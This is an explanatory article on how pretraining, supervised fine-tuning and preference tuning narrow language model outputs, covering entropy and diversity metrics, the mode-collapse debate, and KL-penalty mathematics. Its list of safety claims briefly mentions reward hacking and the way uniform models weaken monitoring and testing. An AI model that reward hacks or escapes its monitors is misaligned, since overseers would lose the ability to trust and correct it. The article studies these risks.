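# Measuring the Diversity and Entropy of Language Model Outputs Across Training Stages

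## Output distributions, training stages and the safety claims

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. How much the answers differ depends heavily on training. A model that has had only its first round of training, on web text, will usually continue a prompt in many different ways, while the chat assistant later built from it may give nearly the same reply every time. Researchers call a large loss of variety "diversity collapse" or, in older writing, "mode collapse", a term they took from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of generative models with a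 similar fault.

Safety researchers care about output diversity because several ways of checking a model rely on comparing many of its answers, which reveals little if the answers hardly differ. Some researchers have also wondered whether a narrower range of outputs shows that training has changed what kind of system the model is. The evidence for these worries is uneven, and the post that started much of the discussion originally named the wrong training method in its title.

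### From probabilities to text

For every token *i* in its vocabulary the network computes a score, *z_i*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, which a user or developer sets when sampling. At *T* = 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Other positive values change the probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at *T* = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" in practice means always picking the most likely token.

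Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.8, the example above keeps the first two tokens, at about 0.67 and 0.33, and drops the third. Both settings change the spread of the text without changing the model, so comparing two models means little unless the settings match.

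A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible answer to a prompt. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so small differences per token compound quickly. If every token in a fifty-token answer has a probability of 99%, the model produces that exact answer about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so about once in two hundred tries.

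Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, as the average surprise of a draw. It is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33 nats, and a coin with two heads has none. Token entropy applies the same measure to a model's next token, which is drawn from tens of thousands of options with unequal probabilities. It can be high even when the model always gives the same answer, because that answer can be worded in many ways.

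### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of whichever token came next. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If writers finish some sentence with "blue" 30% of the time, the ideal prediction for "blue" is 30%, and a higher prediction scores worse. Pretraining therefore keeps the output distribution wide wherever human writing is varied. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

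Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training rule as pretraining but changes the data to example prompts with the desired responses. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from an open course on post-training, lists it first among the steps after pretraining. Its main visible effect is on format. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, the open chat model Tülu 3 405B responds to the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with a full sentence naming George W. Bush and then the dates of his two terms, where a base model would have continued the text. SFT still trains a model to match a distribution, but a much narrower one than that of web text.

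Preference tuning changes the goal to producing responses that people, or other models, judge to be the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those judgements and then adjust the language model to earn high predicted scores, usually with a KL penalty for moving too far from the distribution it started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. Variety in itself does not raise the score, so if one response scores best, only the penalty stops the model from giving it every time.

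Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a checker compares the final answer or runs the tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. As with a judge, training favours whatever earns reward, but the reward is less open to dispute.

Few developers now run these stages once each in a fixed order. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how recipes have changed. The single pipeline of 2022 and 2023 ran SFT, then trained a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning. Open recipes in 2024 went from SFT to DPO to RLVR, and in 2025 DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the central step. By 2026, Lambert and Timbers find recipes splitting into many specialist models, and distillation from several teachers into one student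 becoming more common. It is harder to tell which stage narrowed one of these recent models than it is for a 2022 system.

### How the safety discussion began

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus blamed RLHF for odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI sold through its API. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave nearly identical replies saying that the question has no single answer, with many tokens above 99% probability. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. The older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

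Janus tested whether the tuned model was simply behaving like a base model at low temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text still followed the same template until it became incoherent. Janus also edited answers halfway through and let the model continue. In several cases it returned to the original ending, once word for word. Janus called these endings attractors and found none like them in the base model. Some prompts still produced varied text, though, and a prompt formatted as a Python session produced a fairly uniform distribution of random numbers, more uniform than davinci's.

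Janus tentatively made a much broader suggestion from this, that on prompts that caused collapse the model looked less like a simulator of many possible texts and more like an agent steering towards a particular outcome, but did not claim to know what that meant.

This explanation failed when Janus reported, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead used FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Janus had discussed behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected. People still dispute how far OpenAI was at fault. In a 2025 forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one side accuses the company of lying, or at least badly misleading readers, for ten months of 2022. Another participant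 replies that OpenAI's documents never explicitly equated the two methods but made it easy to confuse them.

The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause of the attractors. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told a commenter that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and already had the attractors, the supervised step would have copied them, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether this happened.

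The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a better test. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes it as a true RLHF model, which OpenAI tuned against a reward model with the PPO algorithm. Researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, compared it with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model for both. (Janus had used davinci for most comparisons, so some of the contrast in the original post may come from different pretraining.) The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. The base model's entropy was not consistently higher across several random-number prompts, and on one it was the lowest of the three. Janus had also found that a comic story about a lawyer for a chatbot kept ending with the narrator walking out. The Conjecture researchers found the same pattern in davinci, with someone leaving in six of ten completions.

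That result also rests on only a handful of prompts, most of them about random numbers, and the team ran the story at temperature 0.3, which would narrow any model's outputs. Commenters also objected to the measure. One recalled an earlier RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and pointed out that token entropy could look normal throughout such a story. It is fair to conclude that a model tuned by supervised methods can collapse on some prompts, but neither post isolates the effect of RLHF. Isolating it takes controlled experiments on models with known training data.

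A different kind of objection was that the loss of entropy is no mystery because developers want it. It came up in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), which defends Christiano's work on RLHF at OpenAI. One commenter worried that tuning distorts a model's picture of the world in unpredictable ways, and that training it to expect politer conversations, for example, would also shift its other expectations. A respondent called it "clearly true and intentional" that models lose entropy across many domains, and agreed that raising the temperature does not restore it. The respondent attributed almost all the differences under discussion to supervised fine-tuning, and argued that the more alarming implications rested on cherry-picked examples or no data.

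It is easy to see why lower entropy could be intended. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a statement and a user asks whether it is true, the useful answer is "probably" every time. Sampling "yes" on four runs and "no" on the fifth would preserve more entropy but serve the user worse. This argument works well for questions with a best answer, but it doesn't explain the concentration on 97 when a user asks for a random number, because that request calls for varied answers. The reply also asked critics to either spell out their argument about risk or give direct evidence of it, which seems fair.

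### When variation is a fault

Whether a loss of spread counts as damage depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks into four contexts by whether variation is desirable. Variation is a fault in factual questions and reasoning, where an answer that differs from the correct one is an error. It is also a fault in safety behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon, because a model that refuses on nine runs out of ten still helps on the tenth. Variation is desirable in creative writing and brainstorming, and in the representation of people, cultures and values, where convergence on a default leaves out everyone who does not fit it.

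A single request can fall under several of these at once. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The medical facts and dosage limits should be the same every time, while the treatments offered should cover a range. The level of description matters too. Two programs can differ in every line and both be right, so variation in how code is written is harmless as long as the result is the same. The paper is conceptual, reports no new measurements, and doesn't address which training stage causes which effect. Its useful warning is that training for one context reshapes the whole output distribution. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the essayist Gwern's website, gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poems, which presumably no developer intended.

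The scheme oversimplifies the factual context. Agreement between samples is desirable when a model has learned the answer. When it hasn't, disagreement is useful evidence that its answer is unreliable. A model that repeats one wrong answer is more consistent, but its error is harder to detect. The first of the five claims linking narrowing to safety starts from this problem.

1. Narrowing disables uncertainty estimates that rely on sampling. These methods put the same question to a model several times and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. If the model gives the same reply whether or not it is right, the sign disappears.

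2. Narrowing hides rare behaviour from tests. A response with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 100 test samples. Push it down to 0.01% and the chance falls to about 1%, yet a million conversations would still contain around a hundred cases. The model is safer per conversation and the test is nearly blind.

3. Narrowing makes model overseers share errors with the models they oversee. Developers use language models to grade and monitor other language models, and an overseer that has converged on the same mistakes will pass them. This needs models to become more like each other, which does not follow from each becoming more uniform. Two models can each have a single answer and disagree.

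4. Narrowing warns that a training run is going wrong. A sharp fall in entropy during reinforcement learning might mean that the model has settled on a trick that earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, known as reward hacking, or that it has stopped trying alternatives. It might also mean that the model has learned to solve the problem. Unlike the other four, this claim does not need narrowing to cause any harm, only to accompany it reliably enough to be worth watching.

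5. Narrowing reduces the range of views that models express. On a contested question, a model that once produced answers from many positions may come to give one position to everyone who asks. It may also give everyone the same survey of several positions. Dhingra separates variety across repeated answers from plurality inside a single answer and finds that current models favour the second, so a drop in the first is not yet proof that any view has gone missing.

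## How entropy and diversity are measured

There are two ways to measure how much a model's answers vary. One is to compute entropy from the model's token probabilities, which requires access to them. The other is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare the texts, which also works for closed models. The two approaches can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, and every metric misses some kind of variation, so readers can learn little from a claim that training "reduced diversity" unless they know which metric was used.

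### Entropy from token probabilities

The token entropy at one position in an answer is

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where *p_i* is the probability of token *i* given the prompt and the answer so far. The three-token distribution from the temperature example above (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Raising *e* to that power gives 2.5, the effective number of options: a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, if such a thing existed, would be just as uncertain. At temperature 0.5 the same model has an entropy of 0.59 nats, or 1.8 effective tokens.

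An answer has many positions, and the entropy at each one depends on the tokens before it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise them all with the branching factor. Picture the possible answers as a tree that splits at every token. If the total entropy of an *N*-token answer is H(Y), the tree is as uncertain as one with exp(H(Y)) equally likely paths. A regular tree that splits into *B* branches at every step has B^N paths. Setting the two equal gives

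B = exp(H(Y) / N)

A branching factor of 2 means the model has, on average, two plausible tokens to choose from at each step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Their contribution is to apply it to tuned models, where the branching factor drops sharply.

Nobody can compute H(Y) exactly for a long answer, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues estimate it from samples, usually 50 per prompt. For a short answer they compute the exact entropy at every position and take the average. For a longer one (they suggest switching somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens) they use the average surprise of the tokens that the model actually produced,

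−(1/N) Σ_t ln p(y_t)

which needs one probability per position instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. They then average over the samples and exponentiate.

This shortcut works because, at each position, the gap between the sampled token's surprise and the entropy averages to zero, whatever text came before. Gaps at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their average over *N* tokens shrinks as 1/*N*, so in a long answer the average surprise ends up close to the average entropy. When Yang and colleagues checked this on the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimate stabilized within roughly 20 tokens.

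Small samples still tend to miss rare and surprising answers. The entropy estimate rose steadily as the team increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, and they advise reading absolute branching factors as lower bounds. For answers of a fixed length, the estimated entropy is correct on average, so a small sample should usually give an estimate that is too low and occasionally one that is far too high. Values from different model families are not comparable, because each family's tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens. Using the ratio between the values for a base model and its own tuned version avoids this problem.

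A single average also doesn't show where in the answer the choices occur. A model that picks between two tokens at each of two steps has a branching factor of 2, and so does a model that picks among four tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second.

The biggest weakness of measures based on token probabilities is that they ignore meaning. Yang and colleagues give two toy examples. In one, a model splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms that lead to almost the same text, so the branching factor is 2 but the samples are practically identical. In the other, a model puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, and the branching factor is close to 1 even though the two tokens lead to completely different text. They also compared branching factor with a standard count of distinct phrases in real models' outputs. The correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or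 absent, depending on the model and the task.

### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy deals with synonyms by grouping sampled answers according to meaning before computing anything:

SE = −Σ_c q_c ln q_c

where *q_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. Some versions weight each answer by the model's own probability for it instead of counting every answer equally. To decide whether two answers belong together, researchers often ask a second model whether each one follows from the other.

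Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and seven answers share one meaning, two share another and one has a third. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats, or exp(0.80) = 2.2 effective answers. This is fewer than three because the answers are split unevenly among the three meanings.

These numbers depend on the grouping rule. If a stricter rule splits the group of seven into four and three, perhaps because some answers add a date, the same ten texts have an entropy of 1.28 nats, or 3.6 effective answers. A looser rule that merges the two small groups lowers the entropy to 0.61 nats, or 1.8 effective answers. Neither rule is obviously wrong, so studies that use different rules are hard to compare.

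The number of samples also limits the estimate. Entropy estimated by counting *N* samples cannot exceed ln *N*, the value when all *N* answers are different. For ten samples, this maximum is 2.30 nats. If a base model has 1,000 equally likely meanings and a tuned model has 50, their true entropies are 6.91 and 3.91 nats. With ten samples from each, the expected estimates are 2.30 and 2.18 nats, a difference that would be easy to dismiss as noise. Small samples can detect a collapse from a few meanings to one, but they are nearly useless for detecting earlier stages of narrowing.

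The single-cluster rate is the share of prompts for which all the sampled answers fall into one meaning group. Semantic entropy is zero for these prompts, so it cannot distinguish confident knowledge from confident error. The rate depends on how answers are grouped, and it falls as more answers are sampled per prompt. If a model's main answer has a probability of 90%, five samples will all agree 59% of the time, ten samples 35% of the time, and twenty only 12% of the time. A single-cluster rate of, say, 40% therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many answers were sampled per prompt.

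### Comparing the texts themselves

Other metrics compare the sampled texts directly, without using probabilities or groups. The simplest, distinct-n, counts the different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) in a set of answers and divides by the total number of n-grams. Length alone lowers the score, because any text eventually starts to repeat words. If a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, the first 100 words will include about 95 different ones, a ratio of 0.95, but 1,000 words will include about 632, a ratio of 0.63.

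Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing by the number of different items that random drawing would produce:

EAD = D / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here *D* is the number of distinct n-grams, *C* the total number, and *V* the size of the vocabulary. Both random texts above now score about 1. The score still depends on the choice of *V*, and it measures only variety in wording. A model that expresses one idea in sixteen ways gets a high score, and EAD can rise during training while diversity of meaning falls.

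Embedding distance is closer to meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector *e*, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The diversity of *K* answers is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

D_SBERT = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

The name comes from Sentence-BERT, a widely used family of embedding models. Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. Scores from different embedding models are not on the same scale, and answers about the same topic may score low even when they contradict each other.

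Natural language inference (NLI) models can be used to measure how often answers contradict each other, because they classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple diversity score averages over pairs of answers, counting a contradiction as +1, a neutral pair as 0 and an entailment as −1. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compare sentences sampled from the answers instead of whole answers, because NLI models are trained on short texts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a scale on which a score above 1 means that contradictions outnumber entailments, and leave out programming tasks, where the comparison makes little sense. They also point out that when a model contradicts itself on a contested topic, the score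 cannot distinguish a range of positions from incoherence.

The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different outputs. Put the pairwise similarities of *n* outputs into a matrix *K*, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by *n*. If the eigenvalues of the result are λ_1 to λ_n, then

VS = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.325 nats, and the Vendi score is exp(0.325) = 1.38. The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and *n* when every pair has a similarity of 0. If similarity is 1 within a meaning group and 0 between groups, the score equals the exponential of semantic entropy. The ten answers split 7/2/1 then have eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which again gives 2.2 effective outputs.

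In practice, similarities are rarely 0 or 1, so the Vendi score depends on sample size. Sixteen outputs that all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other score 2.7, while two outputs with the same similarity score 1.38, even though the average distance between outputs is the same in both cases. Errors in the embedding model also affect the score.

### Pass@k

Mathematics and programming tasks allow a different approach, since a program can check each answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Researchers estimate it by drawing *n* answers, at least *k* of them, and counting the number *c* that are correct:

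pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. With ten samples, two of them correct, and *k* = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 is 0.78. The estimator above is unbiased. A simpler formula, which uses the 20% success rate to get 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, is too low on average.

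Pass@k partly reflects diversity because varied attempts can raise it. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at *k* = 10 the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. A rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k at large *k* is therefore a standard sign that a model's outputs have narrowed.

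Pass@k measures correctness rather than variety itself. A model that finds one proof and repeats it sixteen times gets the same score as a model that finds sixteen different proofs. Random guessing also scores well when there are few possible answers, reaching a pass@16 of 99% on questions with four options.

### One prompt or many

All of the text metrics take a set of outputs, and researchers have to decide where the set comes from. Kirk and colleagues define two versions. They take 500 prompts and sample 16 outputs for each at temperature 1, writing O_i for the set of outputs to prompt *i*. For any diversity metric *D*,

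per-input diversity = (1/N) Σ_i D(O_i)

across-input diversity = D({first output of O_1, ..., first output of O_N})

Per-input diversity is how much a model's outputs vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly, while across-input diversity is how much they vary between prompts. A model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt has zero per-input diversity, but it can have high across-input diversity if its replies differ between prompts. The model whose stories all ended in a wedding party would show that habit mainly in its across-input score, provided the metric is sensitive to endings.

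Per-input and across-input diversity matter for different safety claims. Uncertainty estimates that resample a single question depend on per-input diversity, while an assistant that steers every topic towards the same framing has low across-input diversity. Across-input scores also depend on how varied the prompts are, so they are comparable only between models that answered the same prompts.

### Testing the metrics against people

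A well-defined metric can still fail to measure what people mean by diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) proposes testing metrics by producing sets of responses with controlled levels of diversity, scoring the sets with each metric, and checking how well the scores track those levels.

The researchers ran two tests following this plan. In the decoding test, a language model wrote the responses and the researchers varied its sampling settings, such as temperature. In the content test, crowd workers wrote the responses. They were told to make the content of each set either varied or uniform, and to vary the wording in both cases. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the replies in a varied set ranged from almost everything to nothing at all, and some challenged the person for asking. The replies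 in the uniform set all said, in different words, that not much had happened. The tasks were writing story endings, replying to Reddit comments, and completing three-word openings.

N-gram metrics correlated well with temperature and poorly with content. Metrics that used neural networks to compare meaning did better on content, but human raters were substantially better than any automatic metric. Tevet and Berant also conclude that temperature mostly changes wording, since it mostly affects the metrics that respond to wording. This fits what Janus saw at high temperatures, and it suggests that raising the temperature is unlikely to restore lost diversity of content.

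Human judgments of diversity are imperfect. In pilot studies, people gave varied sets lower diversity scores if the writing was bad, so the researchers had workers rate quality separately and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Sets of more than ten responses were too hard to judge. Raters did better when they scored the diversity of a whole set than when they scored the similarity of each pair, and they struggled to judge form and content separately.

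Later work sometimes overstates what Tevet and Berant showed. Kirk and colleagues, for example, write that the study found all three of their metrics to align well with human evaluations, but it supports only embedding distance. Tevet and Berant tested plain distinct-n, not the length-adjusted version, and it did poorly on content. They did not test NLI diversity. Their support for embedding distance comes only from short texts by human writers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that developers also train and test embedding models mostly on human writing, and that nobody has shown the scores to hold up on language model output, which ranges from incoherent to highly polished.

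### A metric based on prediction

Tevet and Berant released their data as a benchmark called McDiv, which researchers can use to compare newer metrics. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a metric that uses a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. Having the earlier responses in context should make the last one easy to predict if the set is repetitive, but should hardly help if the set is diverse.

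The metric needs a separate base model to do the scoring. It concatenates the *n* responses and records the surprise of the last one, *a_n*, in bits per byte, averaged over random orderings. Random noise would score very high on this alone, because nothing helps to predict it. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply by a coherence term,

D = C × a_n, with C = 2^(−h)

where *h* is the average surprise per byte of each response on its own. If responses average 1 bit per byte alone, *C* is 0.5. If reading the others reduces the last one to 0.4 bits, the score is 0.2.

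On sets the researchers constructed, the score behaved as intended for noise (0.05) and for a single repeated idea (0.09). It did less well on the most important case, where ten coherent responses built on three ideas scored 0.19, below a scrambled version at 0.29. With only three ideas in ten responses, the model can easily predict the last response from the earlier ones.

The McDiv test measures how accurately a single cut-off on the metric separates high-diversity sets from low-diversity ones, with 0.5 equal to chance. The new metric's best result was 0.846, on completions of three-word openings. On the same sets, the Sentence-BERT baseline scored 0.897 and distinct-n scored 0.746. Across nine tasks from the benchmark and its companion sets, the new metric trailed Sentence-BERT by between 3.7% and 21.0%, and it still trailed when the scoring model had 30 billion parameters instead of 3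 billion.

Even these scores may overstate the metric's accuracy. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark. They also found a flaw in how part of the benchmark was built. Workers wrote five different continuations, then picked one and paraphrased it five times to make the low-diversity set. The workers tended to pick dramatic endings, which are surprising, and the coherence term lowers the scores of surprising text. Some of the metric's accuracy therefore comes from detecting dramatic endings rather than measuring diversity.

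The researchers tested the training stages of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, after they had settled on the formula, so this test is better evidence. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. The paper's text describes all three planned comparisons as significant, but its table gives a corrected p-value of 1.0 for the step from SFT to DPO on these prompts. A drop that large and consistent should give a very small p-value, so the table entry is probably a mistake. The same step was clearly significant on a second, smaller set of prompts.

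The metric doesn't depend on an embedding model, so its agreement with an embedding-based measure is informative. It isn't a better measure of diversity, and Khoriaty and colleagues present it as a complement to the embedding-based one.

### Length, settings and incoherent text

A fair comparison also has to account for answer length. Text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so a model that writes longer answers will have a lower surprise per byte even if its answers are just as varied. Branching factor has the same problem, since it tends to decline over the course of an answer. Comparing whole answers from a base model that writes short ones and an assistant that writes long ones therefore partly measures length. For the OLMo-2 test, Khoriaty and colleagues cut all responses to a prompt to the same length in bytes, then dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because the common length was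 under 50 bytes.

Sampling settings differ between studies. Kirk and colleagues sample at temperature 1. Yang and colleagues also use temperature 1 but apply a top-p of 0.9 before computing entropy. Karouzos and colleagues use temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for every model, although the developers of their base model recommend temperature 1. Using the same settings throughout isolates the effect of the weights, while using each model's recommended settings shows the variety that users would get. Both approaches are reasonable, but absolute scores from studies with different settings can't be compared. An absolute score also doesn't mean much without a baseline for the variation expected from people or from chance, which many surveys of deployed models omit.

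The prompt format can differ too. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts and wrapped the same prompts in chat templates for the tuned versions. That is the natural way to use each model, but the drop from base to SFT therefore reflects a change in format as well as in weights.

Models that group answers by meaning also make mistakes. NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts meaningfully different answers, uses a trained classifier to decide which answers are equivalent, and Khoriaty and colleagues note that the classifier is right 79% of the time. If it makes more errors on rambling text than on polished text, it will distort comparisons between training stages.

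Rambling is the hardest of these problems. A base model may ignore the question, switch topic halfway or produce a string of web-page fragments, and metrics that compare words or embeddings count all of this as diversity. When training removes the rambling, the score falls, but users lose nothing they wanted. This must account for part of almost every measured drop in diversity from a base model to a tuned one.

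### Counting only usable answers

Shypula and colleagues try to separate the two by measuring effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs of adequate quality. They began with programming, where a computer can check both quality and meaning. They took 108 competition problems and removed the task from each, leaving a description of the input and an open-ended instruction to write a function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as equivalent if they returned the same outputs on all the tests.

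In its simplest form, the metric is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs generated. For example, if a base model writes 32 programs and 8 of them work, each doing something different, it scores 8/32 = 0.25. If a tuned model also writes 32 programs and 28 of them work, but those 28 do only 14 different things, it scores 14/32 ≈ 0.44, even though its working programs are more repetitive.

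On the programming tasks, the study found that models trained with reinforcement learning had much higher effective semantic diversity than SFT models, with an effect size of 2.49 (0.8 counts as large). They scored much lower on embedding distance, which ignores validity, with an effect size of −2.29. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models. Preference tuning therefore narrowed the range of valid programs, but it increased their number enough to compensate.

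That result makes the tuned model the better choice for generating a large batch of different programs. However, its good answers disagree less with each other, which is a drawback for methods that rely on that disagreement, such as uncertainty estimates.

The simple ratio is unreliable for comparing subsets of different sizes, because a larger subset is more likely to contain duplicates. Shypula and colleagues therefore use an average over pairs. A pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid, or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise, so a working program and a broken one count as different. If a model writes the same working program 16 times and 16 broken ones, 256 of the 496 pairs score 1, for a diversity of 0.52. The simple ratio would give 1/32, or 0.03. A model whose success rate rises from very low to middling can therefore score higher on the pairwise metric even if it keeps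 writing the same working program.

For stories, the study used 100 writing prompts and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The distance between two stories is the product of their quality scores and one minus their similarity. This keeps bad stories from adding much diversity, but it counts quality twice. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.9 and share a similarity of 0.7 score 0.24, while two with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1 score 0.14. Reinforcement learning again scored higher than SFT on the weighted measure and far lower on the judge's unweighted one. The formula determines how much quality can compensate for similarity, which is a value judgement that the study doesn't justify.

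Karouzos and colleagues avoid the trade-off by computing embedding distance twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. The gap between the two distances shows how much of the variety came from errors, and the second distance shows whether correct answers have become more alike. The two distances are easier to interpret than a combined score, but the method only works where a program can check correctness.

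### Patterns that the metrics miss

Quality filters do not help if the diversity metric misses similarities that a reader would notice. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticises work on homogenised writing for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. Two stories can follow the same plot even if they share no characters, setting or phrases.

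*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tests two such properties: the emotional arc of a story and the way it opens. Developers of several training methods claim that their methods preserve diversity, usually citing lexical or embedding metrics. The study found that diversity in both arcs and openings collapsed even in a model trained with methods of this kind. Its preliminary explanation is that human preferences slightly favour certain arcs and openings, and training amplifies these preferences. A method that optimises for varied wording or distant embeddings would not prevent this, and its models would still score well on the metrics that researchers normally use to judge such methods.

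## Mathematical explanations of why training narrows outputs

If raters slightly prefer one kind of story, training can produce a model that writes almost nothing else, because reinforcement learning turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. The formula for this is simple enough to work through by hand, but it doesn't explain every case. Other arguments cover how a model can settle on one of several equally good answers, and how supervised training can narrow outputs without a reward.

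### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

J(p) = Σ_y p(y) R(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here *p(y)* is the model's probability for a whole answer *y*, and *R(y)* is the reward for that answer. The reference distribution *p_ref* usually comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

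KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ_y p(y) ln [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Substituting it into the objective gives

J(p) = −β Σ_y p(y) [ln p(y) − ln p_ref(y) − R(y)/β]

The last two terms in the brackets combine into the logarithm of p_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Dividing that quantity by its sum over all answers, *Z*, makes it a probability distribution:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

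The objective then equals −β · KL(p ‖ p*) + β ln Z. Since Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when p equals p*. DPO starts from the same formula, so in theory the result applies to both main forms of preference tuning.

*Z* cancels when comparing two answers, A and B:

p*(A) / p*(B) = [p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)] · exp([R(A) − R(B)] / β)

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, and β is 0.05. The exponential is exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to 11.1 and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.92. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.29 nats. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for any β.

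Under this formula, training can also raise entropy. If B's reward is higher by 0.02, the two answers become almost equally likely and entropy rises slightly. Whether entropy rises or falls depends on how large the reward gaps are compared with β, and on whether the reward favours answers that were already common.

### Weak penalties and tied rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make *p** nearly single-peaked. If they are right, more data or a better optimiser will not prevent narrowing, because a narrow distribution is the optimal solution to the training objective.

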